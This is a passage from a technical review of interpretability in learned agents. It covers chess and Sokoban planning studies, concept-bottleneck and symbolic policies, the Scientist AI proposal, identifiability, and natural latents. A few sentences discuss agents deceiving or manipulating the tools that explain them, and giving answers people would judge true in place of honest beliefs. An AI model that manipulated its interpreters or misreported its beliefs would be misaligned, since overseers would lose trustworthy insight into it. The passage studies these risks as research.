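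Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often moves this information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, where the network needs it. Blocking this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook, and seem to compute the moves a piece could make after it lands. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from using the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A probe could predict the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

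This is good evidence that the network uses future moves in these puzzles. It explains much less than Taufeeque and colleagues' account of Sokoban, because it doesn't describe how the network finds the moves or compares lines of play. The puzzles are also unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the player's piece has just landed, often by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

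Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth move and fainter traces of the seventh. To test whether the network compares options, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it gave two lines of play about equal probability. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it weighs both. But the layer-12 head mattered a lot in some types of position and little in others, and in some types no single head mattered much. Probes could partly read the square of the opponent's reply, but that square had little direct effect on the choice when it differed from the squares of the player's own moves. Cruz concludes that the evidence cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

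### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Even if Leela's network looks ahead, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations after each layer of the same network straight to the part that chooses a move. This gives the move the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at some middle layer would have produced the winning move, but the full network played a different one.

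The look-ahead still seemed to work in these failed puzzles. The third move's square had the same unusually large influence, the layer-12 head still carried information from it, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The network's output for estimating who will win also rated the position after the correct move above the one after the chosen move in 97% of the failed puzzles. The network had therefore found a good move and could rate it correctly, but neither the look-ahead nor the rating determined its choice.

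Sandmann and colleagues blame a learned preference for safe play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Its late layers also gave more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. When the researchers steered the network against that tendency just before its final layers, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

That is strong evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the steering may do more than remove an override. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, and it failed 129 that it had previously got right. Making the network bolder probably helps with puzzles in general, because bold moves win many of them. Sandmann and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that overrides the look-ahead.

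Puzzles may also be a poor guide to how these networks play ordinary games. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained a newer Leela network further on puzzles alone. It became much better at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points of playing strength, a gap at which the stronger player would score about 82% on average. A mechanism that explains how a network solves puzzles might therefore explain little about why it wins games.

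### Tracing a missed checkmate

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow a whole decision rather than only look for future moves. They studied the newer network that Miłosz and colleagues later trained on puzzles. (Miłosz and colleagues doubt the "grandmaster-level" label, which is based on online games and matches between engines.) Lin and colleagues trained sparse replacements for the network's layers, which, unlike sparse autoencoders, imitate the computation each layer performs. Investigators can therefore trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones, and see which features raise or lower the probability of a move.

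In their main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for another queen capture. The researchers found features that carry information about White's bishop, which protects the queen on h7, and a feature for squares that Black's rook defends. The rook does not defend h7, but when they edited the network so that it seemed to, the probability of the checkmating move fell to 9.3%, as expected if the network uses this feature to judge whether the move works.

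They traced the network's hesitation to White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of checkmate to 91.7%. Keeping the pawn but removing the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. This is convincing evidence for the source of the mistake, which few chess players would have guessed.

The evidence for why the pawn matters is weaker. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network overestimates White's need to defend, partly because the pawn affects a feature for exchanging queens. But changing that feature directly raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points. Another proposed step, involving a threat from Black's rook, changed the probability of the pawn capture by about 3 points. Most of the jump from 28.8% to 90.6% must come from something else, or from several effects acting together.

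Across many positions, the network's two leading moves depended on largely separate features. Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. The average was 7.05%, meaning that the two lists shared roughly 13 features. It fell to 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move and rose to 8.39% when it favored two moves about equally. In the positions with a strong preference, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, and features for the rival move by 1.8%.

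Like the Sokoban network, which extends several paths at once, this network therefore seems to work on several moves in parallel. Its design probably encourages this, since it scores each move from the two squares involved. The features show how the network represents each move separately, but the final choice also depends on anything that favours one kind of move over another, such as the caution that Sandmann and colleagues found.

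### How much the grid helps

Sokoban may make all of this unusually easy. What happens to a square depends mostly on its neighbours, and the network's channels have the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues chose their two variables for these reasons. The network also applies the same weights at every square, so once Taufeeque and colleagues understood how a path grows by one square, they understood how it grows everywhere, a shortcut that isn't available in most networks.

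The chess results answer only part of this objection. Leela's network is far larger, and a bishop can affect a square on the other side of the board, so the analysis can handle more than local rules. But the network also keeps separate activations for each square, and Jenner and colleagues relied on this to decide where to look for future moves. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and preliminary evidence from a small version of Pac-Man, but both games also take place on a grid. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four more DRC networks trained from different starting points, so their result isn't specific to one training run, but they warn that other designs may learn to plan differently.

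The objection challenges the assumption that researchers could find and use such an account for an agent with no board inside it. It doesn't weaken the finding that an agent can learn to plan from rewards alone, and it can't explain away the test with two half-built paths, in which the researchers used their account to make the network choose the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues cite research on how language models anticipate later words when they write poetry, so planning isn't confined to grids. But they point out that each explanation in that research holds only for its own prompt, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input.

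Lin and colleagues' work on chess has the same limitation. They can trace the network's decision in one position, but they have no general account of how it chooses. They also have far more features to label than the 96 channels that Taufeeque and colleagues inspected by hand. Three chess players rated the consistency of the new features at 3.7 to 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.1 for individual neurons. Even so, many features remained hard to interpret, and language models couldn't label them reliably. Some features also missed many of the cases their labels described. One was labelled as an immediate checkmate threat by the opponent's queen. The label was correct in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active for only 10% of such threats.

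Robots' networks are even harder to interpret, because nobody knows in advance how they represent an option. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues could list the five possible values for each square before training any probes. A robot reaching for a carton of milk can move its arm along countless slightly different paths, and its network may not represent any of them as a separate plan.

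## Agents built around readable variables

If a designer chooses and names a robot's variables in advance, nobody has to search its network for them. Some researchers therefore want to build agents that compute with readable variables from the start, instead of training an opaque network and interpreting it afterwards.

The main argument for building agents around readable variables is that people could understand them without a translator. Explaining an opaque agent requires something that turns its computation into human terms, such as a second model that describes its activations or the agent's own answers to questions. This translator can be wrong, and a capable agent might learn to manipulate it. If the computation is itself readable, the agent would have to carry out any attempt to deceive people where they can see it.

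*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* supports part of this argument by proving that no training method that relies only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. An agent that reports its beliefs and one that gives whatever answer people would judge true can behave identically in training, then give different answers to questions people can't check. But the theorem doesn't cover methods that also examine the agent's activations, so it doesn't show that every translator must fail.

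Readable designs still require some translation. A robot has to turn a camera image into "the soup is behind the carton", and a neural network usually does that.

### Concept-bottleneck policies

A concept-bottleneck policy makes each decision in two stages. A concept predictor c turns the state s into a list of named concepts, and the action depends on the state only through that list:

π(a|s) = π(a|c(s))

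For the agent at the door, c(s) might be "has a key" and "door is unlocked". If the predictor fails to detect the key and the agent stays at a locked door, a person can set "has a key" to true and watch the agent go.

The predictor has to learn from states labelled with the correct concepts. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trains the predictor and the policy together by minimising L_RL + λL_C, where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, L_C is the error in the predicted concepts, and λ sets how much that error counts. Other designers train the predictor first, then the policy.

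Someone also has to choose the concepts. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate this by treating a set of concepts as a state abstraction. They start with a long list of yes-or-no candidates and keep a fixed number of them. A good selection does not give the same description to two states in which the same action has very different values. They measure the difference between two states as

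D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

and call the largest D between any two states with the same description the abstraction error, ε. Compared with the best possible policy, the best policy that uses only the selected concepts loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in total reward.

Their example has four squares in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent earns 1 for each step it starts on an odd square and nothing for each step it starts on an even one. At each step, it can stay or move to either neighbouring square. If its only concept is "the number is even", it can stay on odd squares and leave even ones, which is the best policy. If its only concept is "the number is divisible by 3", it can recognise square 3 but can't tell the other squares apart. To reach square 3 it has to keep moving, so it also leaves square 1, where it should have stayed. With γ = 0.9, its average total reward falls from 9.5 to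 9.1.

The guarantee is very loose for the second concept. Its abstraction error is 1.9, so the formula allows a loss of up to 380, although no policy can earn more than 10. The first concept has an error of zero, which guarantees that nothing is lost.

Finding the best selection of concepts is computationally hard in general, so Raman and colleagues sample states from a trained agent's behaviour and use an optimisation program to find concepts that separate the states with the largest differences. The selection must also separate 75% of the pairs of states in which the agent would act differently. They prove that a stricter version of this method minimises the abstraction error. The stricter version performed worse in their experiments, so they tested a relaxed one that the proof does not cover.

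In tests on five tasks, the method kept a quarter of the candidate concepts. When the agent received correct concept values, the method beat random selection and two simpler rules on four tasks. Its reward was 159% higher than the next best method's in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and 44% higher in a simulation of insulin dosing. It did poorly at Pong.

These results compare ways of choosing concepts, but give little indication of how much the bottleneck reduces performance. The score as a share of the task's maximum is a better guide to that. With predictors that were 95% accurate, agents reached 93% of the maximum in MiniGrid, a grid world with a key and a door. In CartPole, which ordinary networks can solve almost perfectly, agents with three concepts and 95% accuracy reached 77%, and no agent with only two concepts got above 38%.

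Raman and colleagues tested corrections with a simulated user, not real people, who fixed a random half of the concepts. They found that agents using the concepts they had selected earned the most reward after correction on all four tasks. In CartPole, though, correcting half the concepts raised these agents' reward by only 7%, while correcting three quarters raised it by 30%.

These agents are still opaque in two ways. The second stage is a neural network, so a person can see the concepts but not how the agent combines them. The predictor also passes on unrounded numbers instead of yes or no. Raman and colleagues chose this to preserve information, but some of that information may have nothing to do with the concept.

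### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a variable labelled as one thing carries other information that the policy uses. Suppose an agent stands in front of a locked door, and the key is to its left or right. Its predictor outputs 0.91 for "door is locked" when the key is on the left and 0.97 when it is on the right. A person would read both numbers as "locked", but the policy can use the difference to turn toward the key.

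*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the correct output, c the true concepts, ĉ the predicted values, and H the uncertainty that remains. If the key is equally likely to be on either side, knowing that the door is locked leaves one bit of uncertainty about which way to turn. The exact prediction removes it, so the leakage is one bit. If someone now "corrects" 0.91 to 1, the agent loses its only clue about the key. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that accurate corrections can make a leaky model less accurate for this reason.

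Most measurements of leakage come from image classifiers. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared "hard" models, which pass on only yes or no for each concept, with "soft" models, which pass on probabilities or longer lists of numbers. The table gives the range of accuracies for three models of each kind.

| Image collection | Hard | Soft | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
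| CUB (bird species) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

On the birds, the bottleneck barely lowers accuracy. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and even a classifier given the true value of every concept gets about 12% right. The soft models' 71% to 75% must therefore come mostly from information that isn't in the concept labels. Their concept predictions were at least 98% accurate, so checking those predictions would not have revealed this leakage. The hard models had almost no leakage, but they were nearly useless on PartImageNet.

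A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored close to zero because it predicted the answer from the image and bypassed its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that some leakage is necessary because people can rarely list every concept a task requires. Models should keep the extra information separate from the named concepts, so that a correction changes only what it is meant to change. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that penalises wrong answers when all the named concepts have their true values. A model trained this way, with 22 bird concepts and 500 additional unnamed variables, responded well to corrections and was 73% accurate, compared with 48% for a model limited to the concepts.

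For each bird species, Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five variables with the largest weights in each model. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two concept-only models share when they start from different random weights. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses its named concepts in a similar way. But 500 small weights together have a large effect, as the 25-point gain in accuracy shows. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a concept-only model explains no more and is much less accurate. That seems right for someone who wants to correct mistakes, but less so for someone who needs to know everything that affected a decision.

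A label can also mislead without leakage. For example, a bird classifier might recognise the species first and then report the concepts that usually go with it. Alshami and colleagues tested for this with synthetic images in which they replaced one feature of a bird with an unusual one. The models detected the new feature only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance, although most of them predicted at least 95% of concepts correctly on ordinary images. Hard models did no better than soft ones, so rounding the values doesn't make them match their labels.

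### Policies written as rules

In a symbolic policy, people can read both the variables and the rule that chooses the action. The rule may be a short program, a set of logical conditions or a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that use decision trees to play Atari games. The agent first identifies the objects on the screen, then calculates relations such as distance and speed from formulas that people supply. A small neural network learns to play from these relations, and then a decision tree trained to imitate the network replaces it. In a skiing game, for example, the tree moves the player right when the signed distance to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels.

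Here the tree itself plays the game, whereas rules fitted to a network after training may misdescribe that network. On nine games, the tree agents did about as well as unrestricted networks or better. However, the comparison favours the trees, because they received object positions from the game's memory, and people removed irrelevant concepts and sometimes added rewards. In the skiing game, the tree agent reached human scores with extra rewards for approaching the flags and going fast, while agents without those rewards did worse than random play.

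Delfosse and colleagues' findings in Pong are the best argument for this design. Their tree agent moved its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This shortcut works well because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both the tree agent and the unrestricted networks fell to the level of random play. Maps of the parts of the image that influenced the networks' choices had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made their play look sensible. After the researchers removed the opponent from the tree agent's list of objects and retrained the agent, it could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

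The readable tree therefore exposed a problem that the standard explanation had hidden, and suggested a solution. But a tree can only use relations that someone has defined. When the relations were removed, leaving only the objects' basic properties, the tree agents did worse in six games but the neural versions in only one, because a network can work out distances for itself. The supplied relations also can't describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. Large trees can also be hard to follow, and Delfosse and colleagues hope to use shallower ones. In games where the objects aren't read from the game's memory, the network that detects them would remain opaque.

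### Agents with an explicit probabilistic model

A decision tree specifies what the agent does in each situation, but not what it believes or prefers. Active inference, an approach from neuroscience, represents these separately. In its simplest form, the agent has one table for P(o|s), the probability of each observation o in each hidden state s, and another for P(s′|s, a), which describes what its actions do. A third table, P*(o), gives high probabilities to the observations it prefers. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

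G = −E[ln P*(o)] − E[information gained about s]

The first term is low for plans that should lead to preferred observations, and the second is low for plans that should reduce the agent's uncertainty. Suppose a robot moves a milk carton aside. If the plan's advantage comes mostly from the second term, we can accurately report that the robot moved the carton to find out what was behind it. If it comes mostly from the first, the robot moved the carton because it preferred the expected result. A list of concepts wouldn't distinguish these two reasons.

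The tables are readable because a person has named every state, which is practical only for small problems. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 joint states, so a full table for one action has more than a million entries. Designers can shrink the tables by specifying which variables affect which. They can also train a network to replace the tables, but the network's hidden states have no names.

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns a world model with separate, unnamed hidden factors and a mask m, which gives each factor a weight between 0 and 1. The policy receives only the masked state m ⊙ s, in which each factor is multiplied by its weight. Training favours masks that keep enough information to predict rewards and penalises large weights, so the weights of irrelevant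 factors shrink. In simulated movement and robot tasks, the policies adapted efficiently to new combinations of skills and objects, so restricting a policy's input can help it. The mask shows which factors the policy receives, but someone still has to work out what each one means.

### Natural-language statements as variables

The Scientist AI, first proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, deals with the naming problem by using sentences as variables. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version. Each variable is a true-or-false statement, and a network called the Predictor estimates Q(y|x), the probability that statement y is true given x. The Predictor doesn't pursue goals of its own. Other software could use its estimates, for instance to block an agent's action if it is too likely to cause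 harm.

For difficult questions, a second network called the Explainer suggests hidden statements that might matter, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities too. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will close tomorrow, and the Explainer suggests "the river is flooding". If the Predictor gives the flood a probability of 0.3, and closure a probability of 0.9 with a flood and 0.1 without one, the probability of closure is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. A person who disagrees can see that this estimate depends on the flood, and can question that step.

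Most training text records what people said, which may be false. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to rewrite a source's claim X as "this source stated X." They would treat "X is true" as a separate hidden statement that may help explain why the source said it. The system could then estimate whether X is true instead of imitating people who say it is.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that writing a variable as a sentence doesn't ensure that the network uses it with the sentence's ordinary meaning. The Predictor might treat "X is true" as if it meant "well-informed people believe X". They reply that each statement has to fit a large body of evidence, including paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory claims. A different meaning would usually explain this evidence less well or make the model more complicated, and training penalises both.

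This reply is more convincing for claims that measurements can settle. Where expert opinion and truth agree in all the available evidence, the data can't distinguish the two meanings, and the network learns whichever is simpler for it. Bengio and colleagues list adequate semantics as an assumption and suggest testing it, for example by checking that the system answers paraphrases and translations consistently, but a system that had consistently learned the wrong meaning could pass those tests.

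The inference is also largely opaque. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues expect the network's most precise answers to be generally uninterpretable, like a physicist's quick intuition about how water will flow. People could ask for increasingly detailed explanations, and Bengio and colleagues argue that training would penalise explanations whose stated steps don't support the conclusion. They concede that the network might still hold beliefs it can't express as statements. They also argue that the Predictor could in principle retain all of an ordinary language model's predictive ability, but they haven't tested this and don't yet have a complete algorithm for rewriting the training data.

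## Whether the variables are unique and can be translated

Naming an agent's variables, whether before or after training, makes sense only if the agent has one set of them. But different sets can describe the same behaviour, just as different rewards can. Suppose a robot tracks a block on a table. It could store how far east and how far north the block is, or it could store the block's distances along the two diagonals. We can calculate either pair from the other, and the robot could push the block to the same places with both. But if we explain a push by saying the block was too far north, we name a variable that only a robot with the first pair stores separately.

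### The rotation argument

An investigator with any amount of data on the block's position might be unable to tell which pair of variables produced them. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain why with a classical statistical model. If we leave out noise, the observations x are a mixture of n hidden variables s:

x = As

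where the matrix A sets how much each hidden variable contributes to each observation. Suppose the hidden variables are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint probability density is

p(s) = (2π)^(−n/2) · exp(−‖s‖²/2)

which depends only on the length ‖s‖. Now let Q be a rotation. Rotating s doesn't change its length, so the rotated variables Qs have the same density and are also independent. We can rewrite the model as

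x = As = (AQ⁻¹)(Qs)

The variables Qs, mixed by AQ⁻¹, therefore produce the same distribution of data as the variables s, mixed by A. If u is the block's position east and v is its position north, the diagonals (u + v)/√2 and (v − u)/√2 also have variance 1 and are independent of each other, so the data give no reason to prefer either pair.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one setting of its parameters can produce a given distribution of data. One way to make this model identifiable is to assume that the hidden variables are not Gaussian. Suppose the block is equally likely to be anywhere on a square table. Its positions east and north are still independent, but its positions along the two diagonals are not, because a block in the north-east corner must be at zero on the other diagonal. Only the original pair is independent, so a method that looks for independent variables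 can find it, though not the variables' order, sign or scale.

This solution works only when the observations are a linear mixture, which camera images are not. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that a non-linear mixture needs more assumptions, such as that the hidden variables follow a pattern over time, or that their distribution changes with something the investigator can observe, like which room the robot is in. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) lists other conditions that can give a unique answer, such as limits on how each hidden variable affects the observations, or several different views of the same thing. Without a condition like these, even infinite data and computing power can't guarantee that a learned variable matches a true one.

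### What trained world models recover

Recent theory applies these ideas to the world models that agents use for planning. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies LeJEPA, a training method that makes the latent states of related observations predictable from each other while keeping the latent states spread out like a Gaussian. Its main result, as summarised in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), is that LeJEPA recovers the true variables up to a rotation, even from non-linear observations, if those variables are independent and Gaussian and change over time by a particular kind of random drift.

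A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so it does not affect a planner that compares distances, but it matters a great deal to a person who wants to know what one of the numbers means. *DSReg* (2026) points out that each learned variable can still be a mixture of several true ones, and proposes a way to separate them. The result also covers only passive observation, so, as *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) notes, it does not establish whether the model has learned how actions change the state.

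The assumption about random drift is a serious limitation for agents. In an experiment with Reacher, a simulated arm, the true variables could be recovered when the arm moved randomly but not when it pursued goals, because pursuing goals took it through only a narrow range of states. Trained agents usually pursue goals, so the guarantee may not apply to data from their own experience.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* tests trained models directly. It calls a world model faithful if different states of the environment have different latent states, and if the model's prediction matches the latent state encoded after the real change:

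f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁

where zₜ is the latent state at time t, aₜ is the action and f̂ is the learned prediction. A model with thoroughly mixed variables can meet both conditions, so this is an easier standard than recovering each true variable.

The researchers trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks, giving them either images or the true state. Many of the models trained on images fell well short of the standard, even when they did well at the task. In CartPole, a version of TD-MPC2 given a single image and the true speeds earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 for a version given the full state. But its predictions of the latent state 30 steps ahead had an R² of only 0.05, against 0.83 for the full-state version. Other parts of TD-MPC2, trained on rewards, had compensated for the bad predictions. When the researchers removed those parts and planned with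 the predictions alone, the image-trained versions did much worse on two of the three tasks.

The models also encoded speeds less accurately than positions, partly because a single image doesn't show how fast something is moving. To test whether missing information was the only problem, the researchers scrambled CartPole's true state with layers of a reversible, non-linear function. This lost no information, but LeWorldModel solved the task only with one layer of scrambling or none.

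According to the paper's abstract, no model solved a task by faithfully modelling its dynamics. This is slightly overstated, because LeWorldModel solved CartPole from the true state with a 30-step R² of 0.999. But that version received the true variables as inputs, so it didn't have to recover them. The researchers present their results as counterexamples and don't claim that every world model fails this way.

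### Several algorithms in one network

Running experiments on a network gives investigators more evidence than the data alone, but they may still find more than one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and rules out the case where both are. Another checks separately whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true.

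Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, using interchange interventions, which swap activations between runs. Both algorithms passed perfectly. In total, the researchers found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to groups of neurons without error.

They also looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves. They found 85 and could interpret each as a set of logic gates in 536 different ways on average. This larger number comes from a weaker test, since an interpretation had to fit the neurons' activations but didn't have to predict the result of any swap.

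Larger networks allowed more explanations. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and groups of neurons. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one. All these networks are tiny, and nobody can search a large one exhaustively, so we don't know how common multiple explanations are in practice.

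Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that a network can have more than one valid explanation. If we only want to predict or control the network, any explanation that lets us do so may be good enough. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that start from different quantities and make identical predictions. But someone who asks why an agent acted wants to know what it checked, and the two XOR algorithms differ in what they check.

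### When the test becomes too easy

Méloux and colleagues matched each variable to particular neurons. Investigators often allow more freedom than this. Distributed alignment search, for example, first re-expresses the activations in new coordinates using a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if investigators may use any reversible map, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof requires four more conditions:

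- There are countably many possible inputs, as there are for text.
- Every layer's activations differ for every input, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

This makes the test trivial because a map could identify which input produced the activations and look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it could select whatever activations make the network output the required answer. The map would then be carrying out the algorithm, and the network would only have to produce the output.

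Sutter and colleagues showed that investigators can learn such maps in practice. They took untrained language models with random weights and tested whether they matched an algorithm for completing a sentence with the right name. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm passed 100% of the swaps, although the models could not do the task. With linear maps, the match became nearly perfect only as the model learned the task.

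In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply that a network can implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm being a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. For example, if a child sorts pairs of shapes by checking whether the two are the same, the child should also be able to sort pairs of arrows. They cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would answer unfamiliar versions of a question correctly.

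Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. Their map for the name task worked on new sentences but failed when the sentences contained names that were not in the training data. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that even powerful maps could not learn the required matches, but Sutter and colleagues found this for only one of the algorithms they tested.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps isn't enough to avoid the problem. We can see why with the agent at the door, which ignores the light on the wall. Suppose its activations include a number L, which is 1 when the light is on and −1 when it is off, and a number G, which makes the agent go when it is positive. Nothing later in the network uses L. In two runs, the agent has no key and the door is locked, so G = −0.5 and the agent stays. The light is off in one run and on in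 the other.

Now suppose a linear map re-expresses these two numbers as L + G and G − L. With the light off, they are −1.5 and 0.5. With the light on, L + G is 0.5. If we copy this value into the light-off run and leave G − L at 0.5, converting back gives G = (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, and the agent goes. This happens because the map mixes L, which records the light, with G, which controls the action, so the swap seems to show that the light makes the agent go even though it doesn't.

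The paper reports a similar result in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to encode this carry, because swapping its value could change the model's answer from 91 to 81. But when they removed the two-dimensional part of the activations that contained this direction, the model still got 98.8% of two-digit sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The researchers acknowledge that a backup mechanism could explain why accuracy fell so little.

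Their plots of the activations provide further evidence. If the network uses a variable, each input should lie in the region that produces the matching output. The researchers found this pattern for singular and plural subjects, which do control the verb in English. For the supposed carry, the inputs were separated along one direction and the outputs along a perpendicular one. An investigator could make this check whenever a swap succeeds.

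### A condition that guarantees translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which variables are certain to carry over from one agent to another, whatever variables the other agent uses. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same world. X₁ and X₂ are two parts of that world, such as the air in two corners of a room. Alice's model contains a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob's contains Λ_B. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common:

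P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

In other words, once we know Λ, learning about one corner reveals nothing more about the other. Under these assumptions, Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's exactly when it can be read from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone:

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. Their main example is temperature. We can measure it in either corner, and once we know it, learning the detailed motion of the molecules in one corner adds almost nothing to what we know about the other.

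To prove that the condition is sufficient, suppose Alice can read her variable from either part. Fix a value b of Bob's variable, and let p be the probability that Alice's variable has the value a, given b. The readings f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always agree, and they agree in Bob's model too because Bob makes the same predictions. So, given b, the probability that both readings equal a is p. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given b, so this probability is also p². Since p = p², p is either 0 or 1, which means Bob's variable determines Alice's.

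The condition is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as a latent variable. Once we know X₁, learning it again tells us nothing more about X₂, so this choice meets the assumptions. If the guarantee covers every variable Bob might use, Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so Alice's variable must also be a function of X₂.

Real variables rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version:

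H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

Here H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Alice's variable when we know Bob's. The error ε₁ measures how far X₁ and X₂ are from being independent given Bob's variable, and ε₂ is the most uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable when we know only X₁ or only X₂.

In the worked example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, records the median (heads or tails, whichever came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε₁ = 0. Someone who sees the second batch can nearly always tell the first batch's median, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Most of that uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about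 0.12 bits.

An agent can translate the bias into the median almost perfectly, but it can't work out the bias from the median alone. The median isn't a natural latent, because two batches of flips remain related even when we know that heads came up more often than tails in one of them.

Wentworth and Lorell hoped to extend the theorem to variables that stay partly random even when we know all the data. An earlier version of their work had used such variables, with weaker guarantees. When they published the online version of *Natural Latents*, they announced a proof that if an approximate natural latent of this kind exists, so does one determined by the data. They later added a note saying that the proof had a "fatal flaw" and that the problem is still open.

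### How far the guarantee reaches

A more capable agent may not make the same predictions as people, and better predictions are often the reason for building one. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the two agents need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. For example, a person and a superhuman chess program might agree about where the pieces are and how they move, but not about who will win. This answer helps with ordinary objects and measurements, but much less with the agent's most valuable knowledge, because its predictions are most likely to differ from ours there.

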